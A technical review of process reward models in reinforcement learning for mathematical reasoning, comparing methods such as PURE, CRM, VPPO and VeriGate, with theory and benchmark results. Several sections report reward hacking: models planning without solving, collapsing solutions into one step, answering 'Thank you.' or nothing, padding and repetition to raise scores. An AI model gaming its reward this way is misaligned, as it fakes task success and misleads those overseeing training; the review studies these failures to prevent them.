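When a PRM picks the best of several finished solutions, it often ranks them by their lowest step score. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that training should pursue the same quantity. Their method, PURE, maximises the expected minimum

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min(r_1, \dots, r_n)\right]$$

where $r_i$ is the PRM's score for step $i$. If step $w$ has the lowest score, every step up to and including $w$ gets a return-to-go of $r_w$, and every later step gets zero. The steps before $w$ share the blame because they led to it, while the later ones cannot change the minimum.

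Ordinary training code adds rewards up, so PURE transforms the scores in a way that makes their sum approximate the minimum:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

The fraction is a weight that is larger for lower scores, and the weights sum to one. As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, all the weight moves to the lowest score. Cheng and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1.

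The next table applies the rule to the scores of a published training example. The first three steps plan the solution and the other six carry it out, with several mistakes.

| Step | PRM score | Return-to-go, sum | Return-to-go, exact minimum | Return-to-go, PURE with T = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 | −0.66 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 | −0.66 |
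| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 | −0.66 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 | −0.66 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 | −0.66 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 | −0.58 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 | −0.58 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 | −0.01 |

Before any baseline is subtracted, summing the step rewards makes planning more likely and solving less likely, so a model can improve its return by planning and then stopping. Taking the minimum instead discourages every step up to and including the worst one. This is imprecise because the sound first step gets the same penalty as the mistake in step 7, while the mistakes in steps 8 and 9 get almost none.

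Extra steps cannot raise an exact minimum, but they can slightly raise PURE's approximation, which is a weighted average. In the pencil problem, restating the question ten times raised the wrong solution's summed score from 1.4 to 11.2, but raised its PURE total only from 0.227 to 0.230.

A wrong solution can still outscore a right one, even if a right answer earns an extra point. For example, a right solution whose lowest step score is −0.70 totals 0.30, less than a wrong solution whose lowest step score is 0.9.

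### Results with PURE

Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on the human labels of PRM800K, then used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 competition problems from MATH. In one version, the PRM was the only source of reward. In another, they also used the true answers to a random tenth of the problems and gave a reward of 1 for each correct answer to those. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems.

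| Model | Before training | Outcome reward only | Minimum rule only | Minimum rule, true answers for 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with summed scores collapsed by step 25, even when the trainer had the true answers for a tenth of the problems. By step 80, average accuracy was about 30%, well below the model's starting accuracy. Training with the minimum rule stayed stable for more than 200 steps, and the versions that used it needed about 30% as many steps as the outcome reward to reach the same accuracy on MATH problems.

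Nearly all of the mixed version's five-point lead on Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes from AMC23, a set of only 40 problems, so the lead is weaker evidence than it looks. The model solved 82.5% of those problems when trained with the mixed version and 60.0% when trained with the outcome reward. On the other four sets, the averages are 46.0% and 45.3%. For the other two models, the lead is spread more evenly and is about 3.5 points without AMC23, so mixing the two rewards seems to help.

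All these figures come from the best saved version of each model. This matters most for the runs trained without true answers. Those runs later went wrong, and knowing when to stop them requires some true answers.

### How models exploited PURE

When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without ground-truth answers, reward hacking appeared at step 270. The PRM's reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The same happened in every experiment that relied on the PRM alone. The team describes three forms of hacking across its experiments, each with a different cause.

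In the first, the model plans but never solves the problem. When asked to compute a sum of three trigonometric terms, it wrote seven headed steps advising the reader to rewrite the terms, apply identities and combine the results, but calculated no value. The table of returns suggests that summing the scores causes this behaviour.

In the second, the model writes its whole solution as a single step. This happened because the baseline subtracted the average step reward of the other answers from every step. If that average is 0.1, a ten-step solution loses 1 point and a one-step solution loses 0.1, though both may have the same minimum step reward. The model therefore learned to avoid the blank lines that separate steps. In the published sample, it calculates the median of a triangle in one long block and gets √545 instead of 30. Cheng and colleagues removed the bias by computing the baseline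 per token and dividing by the maximum length of an answer instead of its actual length.

In the third form, which appeared at step 270, the model answers with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The PRM scores each step from the prefix alone, so it gives a harmless phrase a high score whether or not a solution follows. Tiwari and colleagues saw much the same exploit under the minimum rule. In PURE, using ground-truth answers for a tenth of the problems prevented the exploit. Cheng and colleagues also suggest using PRMs that write out their judgements, but Rahman and colleagues found that policies can exploit those too.

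In a separate run on Qwen2.5-7B with doubled step rewards, some responses became long and highly repetitive at step 361. The checker accepted them because their final answers were correct, so the outcome reward reinforced every repeated line. Training collapsed at step 365. Giving such responses zero reward helped little, because the model switched to repeating itself in different words, which the repetition detector missed. The minimum rule neither encourages nor discourages repetition.

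### Step rewards that are never positive

Another way to stop scores from accumulating is to make every step reward zero or negative, as Clip does. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, train a model to estimate $h_t$, the probability that step $t$ ruins the solution, given that it was still sound before. The step reward is

$$r_t = \log(1 - h_t)$$

The rewards add up to $\log S$, where $S$ is the estimated probability that the whole solution stays sound and reaches the right answer. Extra steps cannot raise this total. Ten restatements, each with an estimated 2% risk of error, would lower it by 0.20.

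The method, called CRM, has no safeguard against a wrong answer that looks sound. Even with an outcome reward added, a wrong solution can score higher than a right one. If the estimate of success $S$ is 0.3 for the right solution and 0.9 for the wrong one, their totals are 1 − 1.20 = −0.20 and −0.11. Zhang and colleagues derive the reward from potential-based shaping and cite its guarantee, but that guarantee requires the potential to end at the same value for every solution, and theirs ends at $\log S$, which varies. When they train without true answers, the estimate of success is itself the objective.

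Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with CRM and without true answers, and it averaged 48.5% on six benchmarks, compared with about 43.7% for the outcome reward. PURE averaged 42.2% without true answers and 46.7% with them. Training with an ordinary PRM led to long, repetitive answers and falling accuracy even as the reward rose, while training with CRM did not. Some of CRM's lead is probably noise, since AIME 2024 has only 30 problems and CRM's score on it fell from 43.3% to 33.3% when true answers were added.

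### Penalising from the first error

The remaining methods check the final answer first and use the result to limit how the step scores affect the reward. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the PRM only to find the first false step in a wrong solution, the task that benchmarks such as ProcessBench test. The size of the scores then has no effect on the reward.

In 3,000 wrong solutions from training, 88% had at least one correct step before the first error, and the correct opening made up 34% of the steps on average. Liu and colleagues then tested whether such openings were worth keeping on 30 AIME problems. On 8 of them, the model failed in all 32 attempts from scratch but succeeded at least once when it continued from the correct opening of a failed attempt. The comparison favours the openings because the model wrote 32 continuations from each one, up to about a thousand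 per problem. Even without the openings, a model that succeeds in 0.3% of attempts would usually fail 32 times in a row but succeed at least once in a thousand attempts.

VPPO gives a correct solution a reward of 1 at its end. It gives a wrong solution a reward of $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, at the end of the steps before its first error or at some earlier point. Steps up to that point therefore have a return-to-go of $\alpha$, and steps from the first error onwards have a return-to-go of zero. The trainer subtracts the group's mean return, averaged over tokens, and does not divide by the standard deviation.

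For one right and one wrong solution to the pencil problem, with lines of equal length and $\alpha = 0.5$, the mean return is 0.58. Every line of the right solution gets an advantage of +0.42. In the wrong solution, "5 × 12 = 60" gets −0.08, while "60 + 6 = 66" and the division after it get −0.58. For stronger models, Liu and colleagues also raise any negative advantage of the good opening to zero. If both solutions were copies of the wrong one, the first line would get +0.33 and the others −0.17, so the model can learn from a group in which every answer fails.

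A wrong solution earns at most $\alpha$, so it cannot outscore a right one if $\alpha$ is below 1. The total reward also does not grow with the number of correct steps. If every solution starts with at least one correct step, all wrong solutions earn $\alpha$ and all right ones earn 1, so the total reward ranks policies by accuracy alone.

The update does not follow this total exactly, because the reward triggered by the first mistake goes to the step before it and is left out of the mistake's own return-to-go. The same discrepancy gives Delta its local signal. It lets training discourage the mistake without discouraging the steps before it, but it can also favour delay. Suppose the model gets a hard step right 10% of the time and then always finishes correctly. An attempt at the step has an average return-to-go of 0.1. If the model first writes a line restating the question, that line's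 average return-to-go is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, because the line receives the reward of 0.5 when the attempt fails.

Liu and colleagues also prove that, for an idealised tree of reasoning steps with $H$ layers and few correct paths, learning from outcomes alone takes at least about $2^H/H$ samples, while learning from their reward takes at most about $H$, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 20 layers, that is roughly 52,000 samples against 20. Knowing where the first error is lets the learner search one layer at a time instead of guessing a whole path. A real PRM sometimes puts the error in the wrong place, so the practical gain is bound to be smaller. In experiments with three Qwen3 models, VPPO beat both the outcome reward and two earlier methods that turn step scores into one number per solution. This held with one attempt per problem and with several.

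### Step scores only when every answer fails

*VeriGate* uses the PRM only for groups in which every answer is wrong. If a group has both right and wrong answers, the trainer uses ordinary GRPO without the step scores. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model produced all-wrong groups for 45.6% of MATH problems, and for 39.9% after one pass of GRPO training.

In such a group, the trainer adds each step's score to the scores of all later steps. It then subtracts the mean of these sums over all steps in the group and divides by their standard deviation. The trainer never compares right and wrong answers by their step scores, so these scores cannot give a wrong answer an advantage over a right one.

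When all answers are wrong, padding an answer with extra steps can still raise its advantage. If two wrong answers have 3 and 10 steps, and every step scores 0.9, the first step's sum is 2.7 in the shorter answer and 9.0 in the longer one. After normalisation, the advantages of these first steps are −0.57 and +1.80. *VeriGate* proves that the advantages stay the same if the model finds a way to shift or rescale all the sums for a prompt together. The proof does not cover padding, because padding raises the sums of some answers and not others.

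The table gives the average accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model on six benchmarks.

| Training signal | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Outcome reward (GRPO) | 24.8% |
| Product of step scores as the only reward | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, only when every answer fails | 26.7% |
| Summed step scores without the gate | 21.7% |
| Summed step scores, only when every answer fails (the full method) | 27.8% |

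The gate accounts for most of the difference. With it, even the crude product of scores comes within about a point of the full method. The paper's headline gains, about 20% for this model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one, are averages of the relative improvements on each benchmark. In percentage points, the gains are 3.0 and 1.6. On AIME, for instance, solving one more problem raises the score from 6.67% to 10%, which counts as a 50% improvement.

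The gate also made the model overfit less to the PRM used in training. In one test, the model trained with the ungated product of scores scored 0.51 on that PRM but only 0.03 on a different one, while *VeriGate*'s model scored 0.20 and 0.14. Both models answered correctly less than 2% of the time, so the reasoning that the second PRM rated higher had not yet led to more correct answers.

### Comparing wrong answers with each other

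*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) uses step scores in every group, but subtracts the wrong answers' average score from each wrong answer's score. Right answers keep their full score. The trainer multiplies the result by a weight $\lambda$ and adds it to the ordinary GRPO advantage.

In one example, the model has to maximise a ratio in four variables. It assumes that all four are equal and gets 3/4, when the true maximum is $(1+\sqrt{5})/4$, about 0.81. The PRM gives this tidy but wrong argument a score of 0.736. Subtracting 0.643, the average score of the wrong answers in its group, leaves a bonus of 0.093. The answer still gets more credit than the other wrong answers, but the bonuses for all the wrong answers in the group sum to zero.

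After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, right and wrong answers are at least 2 apart. The scores lie between 0 and 1, so no wrong answer can overtake a right one in its group while $\lambda$ is 2 or less. Extra steps can still raise a solution's score because it is an average over short runs of steps, with a penalty when scores fluctuate within a run. A series of safe restatements avoids that penalty.

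Subtracting the average score of wrong answers from only those answers changes the expected gradient by $\lambda$ times that average times the gradient of the probability of failing. Without the subtraction, the average acts as a reward for being wrong. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that the subtraction reduces noise without changing the expected gradient, which would be true if the trainer subtracted the same number from every answer.

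Their experiments fit this explanation. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with eight answers per problem and compared the method with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that uses only outcome rewards. Accuracy on 500 MATH problems was 74.9% with the full method, 68.4% with DAPO and 67.8% with step scores but no subtraction. DAPO with twice as many answers per problem reached 69.7%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the method led on three of six benchmarks but had no advantage on average, scoring 42.1% against 42.6% for the better of two DAPO baselines.

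### Normalising each reward separately

A gate controls which answers the step scores can affect, but the strength of that effect depends on when the trainer normalises the rewards. *Process Advantage Signal Shaping* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes "channel contamination", which arises when a trainer adds step, outcome and format rewards together before GRPO normalises them. The reward that varies most within the group then determines most of the advantage. The following example uses invented numbers.

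| Answer | Outcome reward | Summed step scores | Advantage, rewards pooled | Advantage, normalised separately with step weight 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right, short | 1 | 3 | −0.82 | +0.5 |
| Right, long | 1 | 9 | +1.15 | +1.5 |
| Wrong, long | 0 | 9 | +0.82 | −0.5 |
| Wrong, short | 0 | 3 | −1.15 | −1.5 |

Pooling makes the short right answer less likely and the long wrong one more likely. A format reward can distort the advantages in the same way. If the right format and the right answer are each worth 1 point, a right answer in the wrong format gets the same total, and so the same advantage, as a wrong answer in the right format. Wang and colleagues therefore normalise each reward separately within the group and then combine the results. They also average the later step scores instead of summing them, because summing leads to longer answers when the scores are positive and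 makes answers stop too early when they are negative. Their full method improved on GRPO in mathematics and question answering. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) also normalises rewards separately, for agents that operate computer interfaces.

The trainer still has to choose the weights. With equal weights in the example, the short right answer and the long wrong one would both get zero. *PRPO* (2026) shifts an answer's normalised step scores to match its outcome advantage. With eight answers per problem, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 64.4% accuracy on MATH problems, compared with 61.2% under GRPO.

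Tan and colleagues had prevented collapse by multiplying the judge's score by the correctness of the answer, but accuracy on olympiad problems peaked at 46.7%, barely above the 46.3% for the outcome reward. Their final method normalises outcomes over the whole group and the judge's scores only among the right answers, then adds the two, so wrong answers get nothing from the judge. The model can learn from groups in which every answer is right, and the share of answers with zero advantage late in training fell from 69% to 44%. Accuracy on the olympiad problems reached 51.3%. Averaged across six benchmarks, four models gained between 3.1 and 5.3 points over outcome rewards.

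This method can still rank a right answer below a wrong one. Suppose 8 of 16 answers are right, and the judge scores the reasoning in seven of those as 1 and in the eighth as 0.5. The eighth gets +1 for its outcome and −2.65 for its reasoning, a total of −1.65, while each wrong answer gets −1. A score of 0.99 instead of 0.5 would give the same result, because normalisation removes the size of the difference.

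The same effect can turn a tiny step reward into a dominant one. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained agents on tasks such as simulated housework and rewarded them for improving their predictions of what they would observe next. Success was worth 10 points, while the prediction rewards over a whole attempt could total at most 0.1. Yet the agents ended up predicting almost perfectly and completing almost no tasks. In a group where every attempt fails, only the prediction rewards $\lambda s$ differ, and normalisation gives

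$$\frac{\lambda s - \lambda \bar{s}}{\lambda \sigma_s} = \frac{s - \bar{s}}{\sigma_s}$$

so the weight $\lambda$ cancels. Changing it from 0.1 to 0.01 made no difference, and the success rate still ended at 1% or less. When Wang kept the prediction reward but removed the division by the standard deviation, agents did as well as those trained without it. The result is a warning for *VeriGate*, which applies the same division in exactly these groups, whereas VPPO leaves it out.

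Subtracting the mean can also assign credit or blame to steps that had no effect. *LOTAPO* (2026), a method for models that answer questions by searching, measures how much each search raises the probability of the right answer. Two searches that made no difference got advantages of +0.55 and −0.56 after normalisation, only because other searches in their groups had done worse and better, respectively. To prevent this, the method ignores a step score unless it has the same sign before and after normalisation.

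### What the methods give up

The methods above get an effect from the step scores by giving up part of the protection that exact shaping offers.

| Method | Can extra steps raise the return? | Can a wrong answer outscore a right one? | Given up | Gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum rule (PURE) | Only slightly | Yes | The original objective | Training with few or no true answers |
| Rewards never positive (CRM) | No | Yes | The original objective | Training without true answers |
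| Penalty from the first error (VPPO) | Not the total, but a safe line can gain weight | No, if α is below 1 | An update that follows total reward | Credit for correct openings |
| Step scores only when all answers fail (*VeriGate*) | Yes, in those groups | No | Equal treatment of wrong answers to unsolved problems | A signal when all answers fail |
| Wrong answers compared with each other (Rezaei Ravari and colleagues) | Yes, if they raise the average score | No, if λ is at most 2 | Equal treatment of answers with the same outcome | A ranking of wrong answers in every group |
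| Judge's scores normalised among right answers (Tan and colleagues) | Yes, if the judge prefers longer answers | Yes, in large groups | Equal treatment of right answers | A signal when all answers are right |

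## Whether step rewards improve on outcome rewards

Most published methods for step rewards beat training on outcome rewards alone, usually by a few percentage points and mostly on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. DeepSeek tried process reward models (PRMs) while developing DeepSeek-R1, whose base model has 671 billion parameters, but gave them up. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that PRMs are often better for picking among finished solutions, but that their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards sometimes do better.

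### DeepSeek's case against PRMs

DeepSeek lists PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025, also published in *Nature*) and gives three reasons. First, it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling does not scale. Third, a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes extra compute and complicates training. DeepSeek found PRMs useful for ranking answers and guiding search, but their benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning was small relative to the compute they required.

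DeepSeek published no accuracy figures for these attempts and says they do not prove that PRMs cannot work. Its claim that PRMs "inevitably" lead to reward hacking is too strong, since Rahman and colleagues used a PRM's outputs as rewards without a collapse once format rules blocked the easiest exploit. The objections that steps are hard to define and judge are also much weaker where a program can check each step.

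DeepSeek's results with outcome rewards are better evidence than its remarks on PRMs. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, rewarding only correct answers and the required format. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A capable model can therefore learn long reasoning without step scores. DeepSeek published no matching run with step scores, so it is unknown whether they would have made the model learn faster or better.

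DeepSeek rewarded one property of the reasoning text, its consistency of language. R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese, so for the final model DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. The text became easier to read, but performance fell slightly, as one might expect from adding a second objective. DeepSeek used learned reward models only for general requests, to score helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, to reduce interference with the reasoning. DeepSeek used these preference-based rewards in only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

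*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) also reports a negative result, after testing many process rewards on three model sizes and two datasets. The tests split the reasoning at sentences, line breaks or explicit tags. The rewards came from a language-model judge, from rules that checked intermediate values, or from measures of the model's uncertainty. None gave a useful signal, and a reward that seemed plausible for linear algebra did not suit logical inference. The paper describes these many attempts only briefly, so it is weak evidence against any one design.

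### What the theory shows

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, compare learning from two records of the same attempts, one with the reward for every step and one with only the total reward. They prove that learning from the totals requires more data by at most a factor polynomial in the number of steps.

The learner searches a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions for the one whose step rewards best add up to the observed totals:

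$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{(\tau, R)} \Big(\sum_{t} r(s_t, a_t) - R\Big)^2$$

Here $\tau$ is an attempt and $R$ its total reward. The learner then fills in the missing step rewards with $\hat r$ and runs an ordinary algorithm for step rewards. With high probability, the error in the estimated reward of a policy $\pi$ is at most a constant times

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

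where $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ the number of attempts and $\delta$ the allowed probability of failure. The coefficient $C$ measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often $\pi$ takes some action in some state and how often the policy that produced the data did so.

Step errors that cancel do not defeat this method. A fitted function could overrate one step by 0.5, underrate the next by 0.5, and still match an attempt's total. But attempts that reach the same state by different routes also continue in different ways, so to match every total, the errors before and after that state would have to cancel in every combination. Errors that did so would be harmless, because every total would still be right.

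The theorem mainly requires that a fixed policy collected the data in advance, that the true reward function is among the candidates, and that the data cover what the new policy will do. Written reasoning meets the last requirement poorly, because two solutions share a state only if their text so far is identical. Jia and colleagues note that covering states then amounts to covering whole solutions. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to write each of 20 particular steps, the coefficient $C$ is $2^{20}$, or about a million. A learner with step rewards faces the same coefficient, so outcome rewards are still no worse, but neither learner gets a useful guarantee.

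The theorem's step rewards also differ from PRM scores. They add up to the true total reward, so when only the final answer is rewarded, they are zero until the last step and recording them adds no information beyond the outcome. A PRM adds information from human judgement, extra completions or another model, and the theorem does not rule out that this information reduces the data needed. *Save the Good Prefix* relies on such information in its proof that knowing the first error can replace thousands of samples.

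Jia and colleagues also prove that when any policy's advantages are used as rewards, the policy with the highest total advantage also has the highest true reward. This agrees with the telescoping sum for progress rewards. They also construct a task in which using Q-values as rewards produces a policy that falls short of the best by at least 1/3, on a scale from 0 to 1. The guarantee for advantages weakens when a model estimates them, because the errors add up across steps. An average error of 0.05 per step can total 1 over 20 steps, which is the full difference in reward between a right answer and a wrong one.

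Language-model training is online, meaning the model generates its own data as it learns. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to this case. Its algorithm learns efficiently from outcomes if a single data distribution could cover everything the candidate policies might do. For solutions with 20 steps, two choices at each step and no limit on the policies, the coefficient for this coverage condition is again $2^{20}$.

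Chen and colleagues also construct a two-step problem in which outcome rewards work far worse than step rewards. If the reward function has $d$ dimensions, the number of attempts needed to learn from outcomes grows exponentially with $d$, while learning from step rewards takes about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy. The problem may not resemble mathematical reasoning, but it shows that the offline result does not carry over to every task where the learner has to explore.

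Jia and colleagues suspect that any gap in practice between step and outcome rewards comes from the algorithms rather than from a lack of information in the outcomes. The VinePPO results fit this view, since Kazemnejad and colleagues improved on PPO and GRPO with better credit assignment and no new reward.

### Long solutions and rare success

The practical case for step rewards is strongest when attempts are long and seldom succeed, because most groups then contain only wrong answers and GRPO gets no training signal from them. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 answers contains a right one about 15% of the time, compared with 1.6% if the success rate is 0.1%. With answers of 30,000 tokens, the model writes about 3 million tokens for each group with a right answer at the 1% success rate, and 30 million at the 0.1% rate. A scorer that could distinguish better wrong answers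 from worse ones would get some information from all of that text.

However, the scores must not depend on the model's success. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested this on a task that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never solved. The model receives a list of the connections in a star-shaped graph, with ten branches of ten nodes each, and must write out the path from the centre to a given endpoint.

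One study compared Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that uses only outcome rewards, with VinePPO, progress rewards and a method that trains the model to succeed at least once in several attempts. None of the four ever solved the task. Training iterations took about five times as long with VinePPO and progress rewards, and the researchers let these two methods run about five times longer. Both failed because no sampled completion succeeded, which left every step with an advantage of zero. On a small graph with three short branches, which the model initially solved about 20% of the time, all four methods worked, and VinePPO needed fewer iterations than Dr. GRPO.

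Prakash and Buvanesh then computed the progress rewards using provers that could solve the hard task. The two provers were best-of-4 versions of models with about 65% and 85% accuracy. About half of the step advantages were now nonzero with the weaker prover, and about 60% with the stronger one. The policy still solved nothing, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters or words. The researchers blame poor alignment between prover and policy.

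The provers may also have been too strong. If the 65% model's attempts are independent and all graphs are equally hard for it, four attempts succeed 98% of the time. A good first step can barely raise that rate, so the reward mostly penalises harmful steps, which might make empty repetition safer than a real attempt. The test therefore does not rule out that a weaker prover would work better. It also did not include a PRM that judges correctness directly, which could still separate valid steps from invalid ones when no ending succeeds.

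Easier training problems worked where the new rewards had failed. When half of the training graphs had five branches of five nodes, the model learned to solve the hard task from outcome rewards alone. But after training with two-branch graphs, the model often explored only two branches of the hard ones. With paths of only two nodes, it learned to look up the answer in the list and never learned to backtrack. A trainer with suitable easier problems should probably try them before building a PRM, but for many hard tasks nobody knows which easier problems would teach the missing skill.

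### Formal proofs

In formal mathematics, a program checks every step exactly. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, by Kim and Yun, used the proof assistant Lean to provide both step rewards and outcome rewards. A Lean proof is a series of commands called tactics, and Lean reports which of them cause errors.

If the whole proof passes, every tactic gets a reward of 1. In a failed proof, each tactic before the first error gets −0.05 and every tactic from the error onwards gets −0.1. The trainer subtracts the group's success rate from these rewards and adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage, but only at each tactic's first token, which names the command.

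Kim and Yun trained two 7-billion-parameter models on 10,000 theorems, with four attempts per theorem. The table gives the share of problems solved within 32 or 64 attempts on MiniF2F, a set of mostly competition problems, and ProofNet, a set of undergraduate mathematics problems.

| Model | Reward in training | MiniF2F, 32 | MiniF2F, 64 | ProofNet, 32 | ProofNet, 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
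| STP-Lean | None | 55.9% | 56.7% | 17.2% | 19.1% |
| STP-Lean | Outcome | 55.7% | 57.9% | 17.4% | 19.0% |
| STP-Lean | Outcome and tactics | 57.1% | 59.2% | 18.6% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | None | 54.9% | 57.2% | 16.8% | 17.7% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | Outcome | 55.3% | 57.4% | 16.8% | 17.6% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | Outcome and tactics | 56.3% | 57.8% | 17.6% | 18.5% |

Tactic rewards beat outcome training in seven of the eight comparisons and tied in the other, with an average gain of 0.9 points. But outcome training was a weak baseline, improving on the untrained models by only 0.2 points on average. With four attempts per theorem, many groups probably contained only successes or only failures, and larger groups might have closed part of the gap.

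The gain also depends on where the trainer assigns credit. When Kim and Yun gave the tactic reward to every token of the tactic, STP-Lean solved 57.8% of MiniF2F in 64 attempts, about the same as with outcome rewards alone. When they summed the rewards of later tactics into a return, it solved 57.5%. They compared these versions on the same two benchmarks they used for the main results, so the best version's lead is probably somewhat inflated.

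Even an exact check of whether a step is valid doesn't measure whether the step is useful. On a problem from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, the trained model wrote nine special cases of an equation and then called an automatic procedure that could not handle the goal. Lean accepted the nine lines, so they received only the smaller penalty, although they did not advance the proof. In a successful proof, a redundant tactic receives the same reward as an essential one. This could encourage padding, but average proof length stayed stable during training.

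### Search and tool use

Agents that search documents or run code leave records that a program can partly check. Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*, separate this checking from the rest of training. For search, their rules test whether a quoted passage appears in the cited source. For code, they rerun the agent's own tests, and for mathematics they check numerical equations. The trainer receives only a score for each step, so researchers can replace the rules without changing the training algorithm.

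The scores for one attempt add up to at most 1. With $E$ as the outcome reward and $P$ as the total of the step scores, an attempt earns

$$R = wE + (1-w)P$$

Training starts with 50 updates on outcome rewards alone. After that, the trainer draws a random weight $w$ between 0 and 1 for each group, then weights the outcome reward by $w$ and the step score by $1 - w$. Capping the step score prevents the model from earning unlimited reward by adding steps, but the combined objective can still reward a wrong answer more than a right one. At $w = 0.3$, a wrong answer with perfect step scores earns 0.7, while a right answer with no step credit earns 0.3.

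The next table shows Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. Human annotators marked the evidence for each answer, so Xu and colleagues could also test step rewards based on that evidence.

| Reward in training | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 46.8% |
| Annotated evidence only | 47.3% |
| Outcome only | 57.7% |
| Outcome and a language-model judge | 58.3% |
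| Outcome and rule-based checks | 60.2% |
| Outcome and annotated evidence | 61.4% |

Rewards for finding the right evidence barely helped on their own, but added 3.7 points when combined with outcome rewards. They cannot replace outcome rewards because an agent can collect the right passages and still answer wrongly. The rule-based checks gained 2.5 points without annotations. The gain was the same under PPO, and 3.5 points for a model with 9 billion parameters. On questions about images, the language-model judge did slightly better than the rules, which could check whether the agent had cropped an image as it claimed but not whether it had understood the contents.

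The gains on HotpotQA are larger than those in Lean, although Lean checks steps more rigorously. The benchmarks are too different for a direct comparison, but one reason may be that finding a supporting passage is progress towards an answer, while a tactic that runs without errors may not advance the proof. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their agents worked over short horizons. Their experiments therefore do not cover the very long tasks where step rewards should matter most.

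### How fair the comparisons are

Many comparisons count training iterations but leave out the resources needed to produce the step scores. The table lists these resources alongside the reported gains over outcome rewards.

| Study | Size of trained models | Gain over outcome rewards | Source of the step scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Setlur and colleagues | 2 and 9 billion | More than 7% | About 6 million sampled completions |
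| Cheng and colleagues | 1.5 and 7 billion | 2.7 to 5.0 points | 800,000 human labels |
| Rahman and colleagues (whole-solution verdict) | 7 billion | 3.5 points | About 1 million written verifications |
| Kim and Yun | 7 billion | 0.9 points on average | Lean's check of the proof |
| Xu and colleagues | 4 and 9 billion | 3.1 and 2.3 points on average | Fixed rules |

Setlur and colleagues matched outcome training in about a sixth of the iterations, but that figure excludes the completions used to train their verifier. This extra computation can be spread over many models if the PRM is reusable, but it must be repeated if the PRM has to be retrained as the policy changes. In Lean, step rewards need almost no extra computation, because the outcome reward already requires a check of the whole proof. Kazemnejad and colleagues compared VinePPO with PPO more fairly, by hours of training. Rezaei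 Ravari and colleagues also made a fairer comparison by giving their outcome-only baseline twice as many answers per problem, and it still did worse on their smaller model.

Results from small models may also not hold for large ones. In early experiments, DeepSeek found that outcome training did not meaningfully improve the AIME scores of models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, which tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. It saw substantial gains only in models with at least 32 billion parameters. A large model that often succeeds gets more information from outcomes, so it may need step rewards less. Gao and colleagues, who stopped at 7 billion parameters for lack of compute, call for tests on larger models and expect better PRMs to bring larger benefits.

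An outcome-only baseline can also look weak because its training stops too early. DeepSeek later trained another 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2-Math-7B, on outcome rewards for about 10,000 updates, and it reached 22.3% on AIME 2024. Qwen's instruction-tuned version scored 7.9%. The main runs in PURE lasted only a few hundred training steps. A step reward that leads after 200 training steps may have sped up learning without raising the model's final accuracy.

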